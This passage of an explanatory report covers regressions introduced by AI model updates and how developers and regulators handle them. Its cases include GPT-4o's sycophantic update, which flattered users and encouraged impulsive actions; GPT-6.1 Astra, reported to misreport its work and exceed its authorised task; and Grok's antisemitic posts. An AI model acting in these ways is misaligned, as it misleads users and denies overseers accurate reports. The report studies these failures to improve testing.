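| Extra weight on examples the old model got right, without imitation | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Averaging many models | 25.98% | 1.70% |

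Focal distillation removed nearly two-thirds of the negative flips and raised the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Averaging many models worked better, but both the old and the new version had to be averages, each with about 16 times as many parameters as a single model. Yan and colleagues consider that too expensive for large services. On a second collection of photographs, adding extra weight without imitation increased the negative flips from 7.77% to 11.07%, so the imitation seems to matter.

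*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) proposes that when developers retrain a model on a larger dataset, they use weights partway between the old and new ones. In the toy assistant, making three-quarters of the change gives totals of 0.05 for water and −0.025 for petrol, so both answers are right. If the petrol total had started a little closer to zero, no fraction of the change would have made both answers right.

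Counting flips can also miss a loss of robustness, as can an ordinary accuracy test. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes inputs that both versions classify correctly, but that only the new version misclassifies after an attacker alters them slightly.

There is less evidence for language models. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) trained a small add-on for the updated model and reduced negative flips by up to 40% when moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The 40% figure is a best case, and it depends on tasks whose answers can be marked right or wrong. It is unclear how well such methods would preserve a chatbot's tone or its willingness to disagree with a user.

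Developers also use ordinary regression tests. For example, OpenAI checked that GPT-6 Astra resisted the jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions) found in earlier rounds of testing.

### The 2023 dispute about ChatGPT

In July 2023, the paper *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported large changes in ChatGPT's models over three months. When asked whether certain numbers were prime, the March version of GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

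Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that changed behaviour is not the same as lost ability. All the numbers in the test were prime, so a model that had switched from usually guessing "prime" to usually guessing "not prime" would appear to have become much worse at the task. The June version also put formatting marks around its programs. The test counted those programs as failures, even if the code between the marks was correct.

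The reply was right about both tests, but the changes could still do harm. Software that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have stopped working until someone modified it to remove the marks. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the prime-number test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of that drop to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step.

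### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, recent data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

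During this kind of training, a computer scores the model's answers using several reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

In a made-up example, two changes can together make a system favour flattery when neither does so alone. The main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6. Two new signals each give the frank answer 4 and the flattering one 9.

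| Weighting | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 80% main signal, 20% one new signal | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 60% main signal, 20% each new signal | 6.4 | 7.2 |

A team testing either new signal by itself would find that the frank answer still won.

The combined update passed OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in them. CrowdStrike's validator had a similar weakness, because it relied on the same faulty definition as the file it was checking.

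Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, and managers had to weigh the testers' vague impression against good metrics. They released the update, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

OpenAI monitored the model and read users' feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Engineers changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems with behaviour, even when the evidence is only a tester's judgement.

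### xAI's Grok in May and July 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory. xAI said an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*.

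Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports xAI's claim that someone circumvented its review process to change Grok's prompt. Users noticed the strange answers the same day, and xAI reversed the change. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February.

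At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that supplied Grok with instructions, and the update restored old instructions that xAI had stopped using. Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions, including taking some out to see what changed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes them. They told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct, that it should reflect the tone and context of a post, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging. Matching the tone is reasonable advice for a conversation about football. In a thread full of extremist posts, it led Grok to produce more of them.

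The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok's replies on X. xAI then removed the old code and restructured the system. NPR also reports that xAI removed a directive from the system prompt on 8 July.

Even if xAI had introduced all the safeguards it promised in May, they might not have stopped this update. They were meant to prevent unreviewed edits to the prompt, but in July a code change brought the instructions back. A test of Grok's replies to hostile threads would have applied to either kind of change.

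It is unclear what tests xAI ran. A congressional task force asked the company whether evaluations before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). The task force asked about a release on 4 July, but xAI traced the fault to the update on 7 July.

### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

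Users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, although the company had not retrained the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the software and settings that ran them.

On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer documents. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so a user could get several bad answers in a row. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

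On 25 August, engineers installed a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English answers.

The other fault existed before the update that exposed it. To write each word, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate and picks at random from the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that the calculation sometimes dropped the most likely candidate because its parts used different numbers of digits. In a simplified example, one part calculates the highest probability as 0.4012 and keeps only candidates with at least that probability. Another part has stored the same probability in a 16-bit format, which rounds it to 0.4004, so the best candidate is dropped.

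Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they released what they thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in a routine for quickly finding the most likely words. This routine sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the chips were processing together. Turning on debugging tools could make the problem disappear.

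Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trials on small groups. They missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and partly because the evaluations were noisy. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of questions correctly, but only 60% of those sent to the wrong server. On a test of 1,000 questions, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the score by 0.16 percentage points on average, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

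In late August, engineers decided that there were too many user complaints to be normal variation, and they found the faults by investigating them. They reversed the wrong setting on 2 September. They corrected the routing on 4 September, but the correction did not reach every platform until 18 September. Between 4 and 12 September, they reversed the word-selection update for the two models that had shown signs of the fault. They could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, but reversed the update there too as a precaution. Anthropic planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, where the evaluations could catch a routing error.

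### Claude Code in spring 2026

Another decline followed within a year. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three changes in the product around the model.

| Change | Released | Effect | Reversed or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long Claude thinks | 4 March 2026 | Faster answers that users found less intelligent | 7 April |
| Deletion of old reasoning when a user resumes a session after an hour | 26 March | Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
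| Prompt instruction limiting the length of answers | 16 April | Worse programming | 20 April |

The lower default worked as intended. In Anthropic's tests, it had made answers slightly less intelligent and waits much shorter. Anthropic judged that users would prefer this trade-off, but they didn't, and it could only find that out by asking them or trying the change.

The deletion was supposed to happen once, when the user returned. Because of a programming mistake, it happened again at every later turn, so Claude kept losing its record of why it had done things. The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The mistake affected only sessions left idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions where engineers looked for it.

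The prompt instruction limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions. Engineers later investigated the complaints by removing prompt lines one at a time and running a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. A drop that small is easy to miss. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right, and each version answers a different set, it takes about 1,400 questions per version to distinguish a fall of three percentage points from chance. Fewer are usually needed if both versions answer the same questions and testers count those that only one version gets right.

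Users supplied much of the evidence. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before researching the problem. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report, but that the symptoms match closely. Many Anthropic staff had been using different builds from the public, which made them poor test users. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public version, test every prompt change on each model, and gradually release any change that might make Claude less capable.

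### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved before release

OpenAI caught a regression before release in September 2026 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and that it sometimes misreported what it had done or went beyond its authorised task without asking. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the article doesn't identify.

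In NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the new version was less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. This improvement could be related to the regression, because a model that has learned to keep trying may also be more inclined to look for a way around a restriction. OpenAI has not said that this happened, and outsiders cannot check without its test results.

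OpenAI had little to roll back because GPT-6.1 never reached the public. The decision not to release it is consistent with OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to let bad behaviour block a release. The decision also depended on a measured baseline. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so GPT-6.1 could have been worse than Astra and still better than Sol.

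### Microsoft's incidents

Companies choose which of these stories to publish, so the stories can't show what usually goes wrong. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* is more systematic. It uses Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024 and classifies the most serious incidents that had a detailed explanation.

| Root cause | Share of incidents | Example |
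|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | A worn-out chip produces gibberish |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers set up too few copies of a model |
| Code | 21.5% | A program accepts training data in the wrong format |
| Customers' use | 14.1% | A badly built query overloads the service |
| Operation | 12.7% | Someone uses an expired password or key |

The most common symptom was poor performance, such as slow or failed requests (49.8%). Failures to set up a model or other resources made up 35.7%. Only 14.5% involved bad output, either low-quality answers (10.7%) or faulty content filters (3.8%).

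None of the root-cause categories covers a model that learned the wrong thing. Such failures may have been rare among serious incidents, or engineers may not have recorded them as incidents. An operator can easily see that a service has stopped responding, but ChatGPT kept running normally while it flattered its users. The period studied also ended before the Grok, GPT-4o and Claude cases.

The study supports the impression that AI failures are hard to detect automatically. People, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Automated alarms for the AI services were false 11.0% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the others, and AI incidents took 72% longer to resolve on average. Some of this is probably because the AI services were new, since 45.9% were still in development or preview.

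Like Google's root causes, these can't be converted into shares for HSE's life-cycle phases. Microsoft also withheld the number of incidents, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty in these percentages.

### Coding the cases by phase

The published cases can be coded by HSE's five phases as an illustration. Most of them could plausibly go into more than one.

| Case | Most likely phase | Another defensible phase |
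|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Changes after commissioning | Design, if each update counts as a new product |
| Grok, May | Changes after commissioning | Operation, because someone bypassed a procedure |
| Grok, July | Changes after commissioning | Specification, because the old instructions asked for the wrong thing |
| Claude, misrouted requests | Changes after commissioning | Operation, because routine traffic management made the fault serious |
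| Claude, stray characters | Changes after commissioning | Installation, because engineers set up the servers wrongly |
| Claude, word selection | Changes after commissioning | Design, because the underlying fault was older |
| Claude Code, shorter thinking | Changes after commissioning | Specification, because Anthropic misjudged what users wanted |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | Changes after commissioning | Design, because the program didn't do what its designers intended |
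| Claude Code, length limits | Changes after commissioning | Specification, because the instruction was too strict |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Design | Changes, if it counts as an update to GPT-6 Astra |

The cases in this table were chosen because they involved updates, so nearly all of them fall under changes, and a percentage calculated from them would be meaningless. That category also hides important differences. Better code review might have caught the deleted reasoning, but Anthropic could not have learned from it how long users were willing to wait. An investigator would learn more by recording both when a fault entered and what kind of mistake introduced it, as the FDA and Wallace and Kuhn did separately for medical devices.

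Commissioning is also hard to define for a product that changes every few weeks, as the column of alternatives shows. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Each could count as a modification of the existing product or as the commissioning of a new one.

### Change plans for AI medical devices

Regulators have to decide which of these updates need a new approval. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve certain future changes along with the device itself. Congress authorised this in December 2022. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. After approval, it can make those changes without another application if it follows the plan.

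Suppose a hospital program flags brain scans that may show bleeding. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as it still detects at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. The manufacturer could also limit negative flips, for example by requiring the new version to find at least 99% of the bleeds the old one found. If the FDA had approved the program only for adults, the plan would not cover using it on children.

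The time saved could be considerable. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found a median review time of 162 days for the 168 AI-enabled devices authorised in 2024. A manufacturer that wanted to retrain its model every three months could not wait that long for each review.

Only 28 of those 168 devices (16.7%) had such a plan, and 15 of the 28 were for radiology. These figures are a poor guide to how widely the plans are used today, because the FDA issued its final guidance on them for AI-enabled software in December 2024, after it had authorised most of those devices. The FDA published an updated version in August 2025.

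An update can satisfy a plan and still have a problem that the plan's tests don't measure. The GPT-4o update would have satisfied a plan based on OpenAI's evaluations at the time, since none of them measured sycophancy. A medical plan has the advantage of covering a narrow task with known right answers, but its tests could still omit a type of patient.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

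Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that helps decide whom to hire, must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer or another company that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

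If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider defined in advance and included in the original assessment don't count as substantial. For example, the provider of a hiring system could plan for monthly retraining within stated limits on accuracy. But using the system to choose which employees to dismiss would be a new purpose.

These rules don't yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Most high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date stay exempt until someone changes their design significantly. This spares providers from reassessing every old system at once, but also gives them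 a reason to avoid significant design changes.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Grok and Claude, come under separate rules. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 address when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Computing power is a convenient measure of retraining but a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. For example, the prompt change that made Grok talk about South Africa required no training.
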